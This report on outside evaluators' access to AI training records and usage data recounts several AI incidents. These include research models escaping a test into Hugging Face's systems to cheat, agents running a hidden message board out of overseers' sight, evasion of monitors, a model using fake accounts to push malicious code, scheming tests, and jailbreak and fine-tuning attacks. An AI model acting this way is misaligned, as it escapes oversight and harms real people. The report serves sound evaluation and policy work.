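The record of changes matters because a developer can unintentionally make its own evidence unreliable. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and respond by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but Apollo argues that doing it often enough becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide such thoughts. The final model's clean reasoning would then be weak evidence of its intentions, and an evaluator could discover this only from a record of what staff saw and how they reacted.

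OpenAI has accepted part of this approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In November, OpenAI agreed to a limited pilot in which Apollo will assess the four claims using selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

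### The Hugging Face incident

Apollo's main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then gone to the police without knowing who the attacker was.

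*OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in May, agents running on an internal research model began using Artifactory, a service for downloading software packages, as a message board by leaving files there for each other. They also found an exploit that made Artifactory send internet requests for them, and they shared it on the board.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. An internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced a June 27 alert from a monitoring tool to the message board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The response to a security incident on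 July 5 happened to clear the board, though the responders didn't know it existed. By July 8, agents stuck on their tasks had rebuilt it by encoding messages in directory names. METR counted 1,206 agents that communicated this way and over 700 that took part in the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says that the main driver of the incident was an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and operating under reduced safeguards. A pre-release test would have come too late, because the model did the damage while OpenAI was still studying it. An outsider testing a single copy on separate computers also couldn't have seen how the model would act with Artifactory to exploit and hundreds of other agents to join, or how OpenAI's staff would handle an alert.

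Such a test might have revealed the underlying tendency, though. In June, METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting its test environment. That made an escape more plausible but didn't show that one was already under way.

Access to the training process could have revealed more. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's investigation found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Someone checking the graders and high-scoring attempts might have found this earlier. The logs and alerts contained evidence of the escape, but OpenAI's staff had the alerts and let the test continue. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An outsider with the same records would have needed to judge them better than the staff did and get someone to act.

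The incident is weaker evidence for Apollo's worry about scheming. OpenAI attributes it to four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from each other. None of these requires a model with a stable hidden goal that becomes harder to detect as training goes on.

Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research (2026) sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their review covered June 26 to July 13 and concentrated on the last week. It excluded earlier incidents from training, so the finding about what training rewarded still rests on OpenAI's own account.

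### How little developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores AI companies on what they publish about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed some questions and added companies. They found companies especially secretive about training data and computing power. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

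Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores OpenAI on o3 and o4-mini, shows how little a company may reveal. OpenAI earned one point on the first 28 questions, which cover training data, computing power and environmental costs. That point was for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI earned none for the size of the dataset, the mix of languages, or whether any named third party had direct access to the data.

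### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have several reasons to keep these records private, and some are better than others.

Copyright is an obvious reason for companies to withhold training data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A published list of sources would help other authors sue. This explains the secrecy, but avoiding liability for past conduct is a poor public justification for it. Copyright risk also doesn't rule out confidential inspection. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's representatives search training data on machines it provided. To find out what reinforcement learning rewarded, evaluators mostly need tasks and scores rather than books.

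Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish whole datasets, which can contain personal details and, as with LAION-5B, illegal material. Letting researchers inspect the data under controlled conditions reduces this risk. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for access equivalent to what a company's highly privileged employees have, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Privacy gives a company little reason to withhold its graders or the record of changes it made during training.

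Apollo points out that outsiders could examine a training run while it is still going, so the work needn't delay a release. It would still take up staff time, and Apollo has the impression that alignment teams are already rushed. The least burdensome option is for outsiders to send a fixed set of tests, which the company runs on its own checkpoints. Apollo thinks developers should start doing this right away, although outsiders can't adapt the tests as they learn.

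The hardest objection to answer is that access could expose trade secrets. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that a person could pass on in a few sentences, such as a better algorithm. A company can protect the first kind by keeping the evaluators' work on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. It has to protect the second kind mainly through confidentiality agreements, because evaluators will remember what they read. Financial auditors and chip factories already handle rivals' secrets this way. Apollo suggests starting with an outdated training run, or with only the data used between two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently. An outdated run would let evaluators develop their methods at less risk to the company, but they couldn't use it to determine whether the model now in training is safe.

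## Access to records of how people use AI

Finding out how often a chatbot reinforces delusions, how it usually answers people in crisis, or what people misuse it for requires records of real conversations. An outside researcher can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Zulu, but can't learn from those tests whether anyone asks it dangerous questions in Zulu. The company can look that up, while outsiders mostly have to rely on conversations that users agreed to share or statistics that the company chose to publish.

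### Why tests don't give real-world rates

Failure rates in a test depend on the mix of prompts, which the testers choose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's rules in 91% of cases on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce failures and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the result doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users get bad answers.

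Real conversations can also be much longer than those used in tests. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave each model an excerpt ending with a user's message, usually no more than 20 messages long, and had another model grade the reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the excerpt included another 350 earlier messages.

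Even rerunning a model on saved conversations doesn't recreate what happened. GPT-4o had written about 64% of the original replies, and 86.2% of the original replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, 50.3% of its replies did. Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers had deliberately chosen passages in which the chatbot behaved badly. But standing instructions or memories of earlier chats, which the replay left out, may also have influenced ChatGPT's original replies. Without the company's records, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

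### What outsiders can get

Some researchers have collected conversations themselves. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that another public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) asked people who felt a chatbot had harmed them to donate their logs.

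Companies analyze their own traffic. Anthropic built a tool for this called *Clio* (2024) and used it for its Economic Index, which tracks the work people do with Claude. OpenAI published a study called *How People Use ChatGPT* in 2025 and turned it into a regular data series, Signals, in February 2026. Courts can also order a company to hand over conversations.

| Source | Size | Who is in it | Who is missing | Can outsiders check it? |
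|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1 million conversations, April 2023 to May 2024 | People who accepted free access in return for sharing | People who wouldn't share; users of ChatGPT's own site | Yes, anyone can download it |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations with 25 models, from up to 210,000 IP addresses | Visitors to two testing sites | Most ordinary chatbot users | Yes, but with little information about users |
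| Donated logs | 391,562 messages from 19 people | People who reported harm, or their relatives | Unharmed users; logs not in English | Partly; the code and labels are public, but the full logs aren't |
| Economic Index, first study | Over 4 million conversations | Users of Claude.ai | Users of other services; topics too rare to report | Not against the original conversations |
| Signals, first version | 100,000 messages a month, July 2024 to December 2025 | A random sample of ChatGPT's consumer traffic | Minors, business users, people who opted out of training, banned accounts, deleted chats | Partly; the classifier instructions are public, but the messages aren't |
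| OpenAI's crisis rates | Not stated | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Not stated | No |
| Logs in the *New York Times* copyright case | 20 million conversations | A sample of ChatGPT users | Anyone outside the sample | Only people working on the case |

The two public sets are the easiest to check, but their users probably behave differently from ordinary ones. People who know that strangers will read their chats may not mention suicidal thoughts. *WildFeedback* (2024) notes that most WildChat conversations are a single exchange, so they can't show a delusion developing over weeks. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which suggests that the two sites attracted different kinds of users. Researchers can use these sets to learn what kinds of misuse exist, but not how common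 they are on ChatGPT. A later WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only conversations from before September 2024 because the later traffic had huge, seemingly unexplained spikes.

The donated logs, by contrast, show in great detail what happened to a few people. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. But Moore and colleagues recruited people, partly through a support group, because they had been harmed, so the logs can't show how often ordinary users get such replies.

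A larger and more representative donation project seems feasible. People can already get their own records. OpenAI received about 1.63 million requests for personal data in 2024 and fulfilled nearly all of them, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) proposed that companies add an option to share chat histories directly with researchers. If researchers recruited users at random, before anything had gone wrong, they could estimate how often problems occur, although the data would still exclude people who refused.

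Signals has a much better sample for most purposes, but its exclusions make it less useful for safety research. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that the first version left out banned accounts, which probably include many of the worst misusers, and people who gave their age as under 18. The published topics include writing, technical help and self-expression, but not suicide, delusions or misuse. The classifier also used at most ten earlier messages, too few to recognize a slow decline. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) have since updated the series to version 3.0, under a license that lets anyone reuse the data, and OpenAI now has figures for September 2026.

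The main figures on users in crisis come from OpenAI, which published them in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so if the 0.15% rate still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have had conversations with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

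These estimates are sensitive to small classification errors because the events are so rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users who show real signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among a million users, 1,500 of whom show real signs, it would flag 1,350 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Without a correction, the estimated rate would be about 0.23% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem but didn't publish its classifier's error rates with the estimates. It also said that its update had cut undesirable responses to suicidal users by about 65% in real traffic, but it didn't give the rate before or after, which could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

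OpenAI's newest data program for researchers won't fill this gap. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for an Economic Research Exchange, which offers grants and approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement. All ten suggested topics are economic, and the company said it "will not under any circumstances be sharing conversation data", so a study of how chatbots reinforce delusions would be a poor fit. OpenAI lists 14 projects in the first cohort.

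Lawsuits can force companies to hand over records that they would not volunteer. In the copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. That is probably enough to study fairly rare failures, but the lawyers and experts who receive the logs can use them only for the case. Lawsuits over suicides and delusions are more relevant to AI safety research. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a court had coordinated a number of these cases in California. Their logs could show what happened to particular people, but lawyers choose cases and passages that help their clients, so the excerpts that reach the public do not show how often such things happen.

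### What privacy protection costs

The simplest protection is to remove names, addresses and other identifiers. Software finds most of them, but it misses some, and a person's story can identify them even without a name. The *DelusionEval* team ran two programs over its transcripts and then had eight people check the selected passages by hand. Checking by hand was practical for passages of up to 20 messages but not for much longer ones, so the team didn't release the long versions, which showed how failures increase with length.

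Clio publishes summaries of groups instead of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation. According to *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), its instructions forbid names, locations, phone numbers and all proper nouns.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group below a minimum size, for example 50 conversations.
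3. A model writes a description of each remaining group.
4. Another model scores the description for privacy from 1 to 5.

Clio's minimum group size can hide what a safety researcher is looking for. If a chatbot encouraged a particular method of suicide in 30 conversations, Clio might discard the whole group. *CLIOPATRA* shows that private information can still leak despite Clio's safeguards. *Urania* (2025) calls these safeguards heuristic, meaning they are sensible precautions without a mathematical guarantee, and proposes a similar system based on differential privacy, which does have one.

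Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures, so that nobody can learn much about any one record from them. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of records that differ by one message, *M* the procedure that produces the published figures, and *S* any set of possible results. *M* is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. In the first version of Signals, OpenAI set ε to 2 and δ to one divided by the number of messages. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that had a 1% chance without your message could have at most about a 7.4% chance with it, ignoring δ. Seeing that result would be some evidence, but not proof, that your message was in the data.

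To achieve this, OpenAI adds noise to its counts. One message can affect 21 sets of figures, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each, so its greatest combined effect is √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. For 100,000 messages, OpenAI's formula then gives noise with a standard deviation of about 14 messages. (OpenAI actually uses less, because taking a random sample already gives people some privacy.)

An error of 14 hardly matters for a topic with 20,000 messages. But OpenAI estimated that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which would be 50 in a sample of 100,000. With that much noise, the published count would fall between about 23 and 77 in 95% of cases. If OpenAI split those 50 messages by age or US state, the figures would be nearly useless.

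The guarantee also applies to each message rather than each person. Under the formula, ε rises from 2 for one message to 20 for ten messages from the same person, which raises the allowed ratio from 7.4 to about 485 million. A random sample is unlikely to include ten messages from the same person, so the practical risk is much smaller than that. But a researcher who wanted to follow people over time would need many messages from each person, and protecting all of a person's messages together would require far more noise.

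### Full transcripts from people who harmed themselves

Suppose a psychiatrist asks a company for the full transcripts of users who later harmed themselves. She wants to know whether the chatbot's replies got worse over time and whether they contributed to the harm. None of the methods above would be enough, because she has to read long conversations from identifiable cases.

The public has a considerable stake in her work because hundreds of millions of people use these products, and companies have far more evidence about such cases than anyone else. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harm, and of borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, with independent researchers through secure repositories.

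Borderline cases matter because the psychiatrist can't answer her second question with the transcripts she asked for. People who harmed themselves may have been at high risk before they used the chatbot, so she would have to compare them with similar users who didn't harm themselves. That requires private conversations from many more people. The company usually won't know what happened to a user afterwards, so someone would have to match accounts to hospital or death records. That matching requires the identifiers that privacy rules are supposed to remove.

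Companies have good reason to be careful with chat transcripts, but the industry's record makes privacy a less convincing excuse for refusing all access. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas et al., 2026) examined 42 chatbot platforms and found that nine sent users' exact prompts to outside tracking companies. That is a reason to stop the tracking, but it does not justify giving researchers equally free access. Users, and the relatives and friends they wrote about, still have a claim to privacy.

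Consent would resolve much of the conflict. Researchers can ask survivors once they are well enough to decide. If the user has died, relatives are an imperfect substitute, since the user may have told the chatbot things they were hiding from their family. Relatives did provide some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. A company could also ask users in advance whether approved researchers may read their chats if they come to serious harm, much as people register as organ donors.

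There is a strong case for letting the psychiatrist read full transcripts in a secure research facility if the users consent. The case is much weaker if they don't, because she can learn a good deal without reading the transcripts. She could send the company a grading program to run on its own records and get back only counts. The counts could show how often the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm, if someone independent checked a sample of the grades and confirmed that the company hadn't left out the worst conversations.

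## What external researchers have found

External researchers have found flaws in AI models that millions of people were already using, and developers have fixed some of them. It's harder to say how much difference the researchers' access made, because a developer might have found the same flaw a month later, known about it already, or heard about it and done nothing.

### Two results from 2023

The models tested in two of the best-known studies of 2023 are long out of date, but researchers are still working on the problems those studies found.

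In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it began to write other things, including passages it had memorized in training. To confirm this, the researchers compared its output with several terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches at least 50 tokens long. With only black-box access, and for about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages, some containing people's contact details.

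The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT then began to flag such requests as possible violations of its rules, which made the trick harder but left the memorized text in the model. OpenAI probably wouldn't have found this soon by itself. ChatGPT had been public for more than seven months, and it appeared to have memorized very little on the usual tests. Production models can still output memorized text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel.

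In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to any customer. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised its rate of harmful answers on 330 test requests from about 2% to nearly 90%. Training it instead on ordinary instructions with no harmful content raised the rate to roughly 30%.

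OpenAI already screened customers' training files, so it presumably knew that harmful examples could undo a model's refusals. It may not have known that customers could undo them by accident. Screening was also easy to evade. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues used training examples that each looked harmless, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time.

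### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to them.

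The most informative part of the design was a control experiment in which the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class. The effect disappeared, although the code was the same, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code. The 20% figure covers only questions the researchers picked, so it doesn't predict how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

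They noticed the effect while studying something else. OpenAI might well have missed it for some time, since few people who train a model to write bad code would think to ask it about enslaving humans. The outsiders had grey-box access, but OpenAI's staff could look inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues traced much of the effect to internal patterns associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. Outsiders also made progress by reproducing the effect in small open-weight models.

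### Training models not to scheme

Apollo Research and OpenAI worked together on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding relevant information. Apollo tested the models before and after this training and could read their raw chain of thought. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

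The training also made the models more likely to mention that they were being tested. The researchers varied this awareness and found that models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. OpenAI could probably have tried the training without help, but Apollo's specialized tests made the result easier to challenge. The work was joint, so it isn't an independent check on OpenAI.

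### Harm to users

Researchers have made some of the most consequential findings about harm to users without special access to a model. In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It repeated 60 prompts and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. OpenAI announced parental controls within a month, but the study probably influenced that decision less than a lawsuit filed against the company in the meantime by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide.

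The evidence that Reuters caused a change is stronger. In August 2025, its reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company was therefore unlikely to correct them without outside pressure. Reuters had process access only because someone leaked the document.

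### METR's assessments of whole companies

In 2026, METR began to assess AI companies as well as individual models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially more plausible within months.

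The evidence of motive mostly concerned cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one hard programming task, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

METR also drew on a three-week test in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and looked for weaknesses in how the company monitored its agents. He got past the monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks this would have been very hard for the models of the time. Anthropic fixed one weakness within a day. In October, METR announced that a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had also found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

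METR has also checked Anthropic's own arguments that its models are safe enough, which Anthropic publishes in risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

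METR reached a similar verdict in October on how the August report dealt with misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

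### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's largest assessment of a single company, which came out on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, but didn't test the models themselves.

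Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures behind this:

- A combined benchmark score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
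- Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

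Outsiders can check whether the public numbers fit together, as Cotra (2026) tried to do in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Computing power wasn't growing faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the acceleration. She estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work done, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. She settles on about ten times because new ideas also get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve. The match is encouraging, but METR considered those polls very loose evidence.

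### Whether the companies would have found out anyway

Anthropic already knew much of what METR found about the speed of its research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documents on recent models had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, then about 1.7 times. In its public August report, Anthropic said the speed-up had not yet reached two times. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR mainly helped the public by showing how close Anthropic was to a threshold in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

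Companies can miss incidents in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had overlooked some records, which contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed these records in August while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in themselves, but without METR's review they might have found it much later or not at all.

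The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had warnings before the Hugging Face attack but misjudged them.

### Does more access mean more safety?

External access makes a model safer only if outsiders find a problem, the company would otherwise have missed it, and someone then fixes it. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders find a serious problem in half of their projects, that companies would have missed 40% of these problems, and that companies fix half of the ones they would have missed. Half of the projects would then produce an alarming report, but only one in ten (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1) would make a model safer.

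The published record probably makes access look more productive than it is. Researchers who find nothing often don't publish, and companies could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without anyone announcing it. But some benefits don't appear in the record either, such as the care a company takes because it knows outsiders will look.

Findings can also lead to little change, or to changes that nobody has checked. OpenAI says it has patched the monitoring flaws that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR hasn't verified this. The effect of outside advice is better documented for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Outside experts reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst harm someone could do with the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the experts' advice changed the method, and that the company published its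 reasons for rejecting some suggestions. It's still hard to know whether the model became safer.

Outside testing can also do harm. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to accept malicious code. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

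Deeper access hasn't reliably led to bigger changes. Reuters got Meta to rewrite its rules with one leaked document, while METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic have so far mostly produced public concern and, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports, calls for regulation. The comparison isn't fair, because a company can delete a few sentences much more easily than it can slow down its research. Nobody could have estimated the speed of Anthropic's research from an ordinary Claude account, so the record supports giving outsiders deeper access to answer such questions, but it doesn't show that companies will act on the answers.

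| Finding | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT could reveal memorized training data (2023) | Black-box | OpenAI flagged the prompt; the memorized text remained |
| Ten examples could undo safety training (2023) | Grey-box: fine-tuning | Later attacks still got past screening |
| Training on insecure code caused broad misbehavior (2025) | Grey-box: fine-tuning | OpenAI found a partial explanation and a way to reverse it |
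| Anti-scheming training reduced covert actions (2025) | Grey-box: raw reasoning, with OpenAI doing the training | Large drop in tests; uncertain effect in real use |
| ChatGPT gave harmful answers to supposed teenagers (2025) | Black-box | Parental controls followed, but so had a lawsuit |
| Meta's rules allowed sensual chats with children (2025) | Process: leaked document | Meta removed the passages |
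| Small rogue deployments were plausible at four companies (2026) | Grey-box and process | Anthropic fixed a weakness in its monitoring |
| Anthropic's evidence couldn't rule out misalignment (2026) | Process: internal risk report | Public criticism of the evidence |
| Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast (2026) | Process: records and interviews | Calls for regulation |
| Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people in a test (2026) | Grey-box: safeguards off | AISI changed its tests; Anthropic investigated |

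## Access programs run by AI companies, from API credits to embedded evaluators

AI companies give outside researchers access in three main ways. Researchers with a suitable project can apply for free use of the public models. A smaller group of government institutes and nonprofits tests new models before release. Since 2026, a few teams have also worked inside the companies as embedded evaluators.

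### Programs open to applicants

The simplest programs give researchers API credits, which pay for requests to models that are already public. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in credits and considered applications every three months. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program was mainly for work on AI safety and alignment. Google's Gemini Academic Program was for university researchers and could also raise their request limits. Each company chose who got the credits.

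Credits make a study cheaper, but they don't pay for much testing. Ines, the linguist testing a chatbot in Zulu, needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. With $1,000 in credits, she could spend a third of a cent on each trial. At $10 per million tokens, that would buy about 330 tokens, or one short answer, and Zulu usually takes more tokens than English. She would also be testing the model through the API, while her question was about the chatbot, which has its own filters.

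Credits don't change what a company's usage policy forbids, so a researcher with a grant can still lose her account for jailbreaking. A few narrower programs relax the rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI launched a Bio Bug Bounty for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat its biology safeguards in general rather than for one question. OpenAI's Trusted Access program lets vetted users make hacking requests that the model would refuse from anyone else.

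Companies also steer applicants toward particular subjects, as OpenAI does with its Economic Research Exchange. Researchers can apply for funding to study a safety question, but OpenAI hasn't asked for proposals on that subject.

### Testing before release

Outsiders who test a model before release usually get more access than customers do. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, some of its own test results and versions with fewer safeguards, and let several organizations read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't provide this deeper access by default, only when it accepts that an evaluation needs it.

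Some outside assessors design their own tests, while others answer a question OpenAI gives them. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and had them try their own biological scenarios. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

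The time allowed for outside testing before release varies, and some companies have skipped such testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 was between two and three weeks, less than the 20 business days that the EU's code considers appropriate. Evaluators could send more requests than paying customers but still had a cap. xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported giving evaluators more than three weeks of access with no cap on requests, but it declined to name them, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm this.

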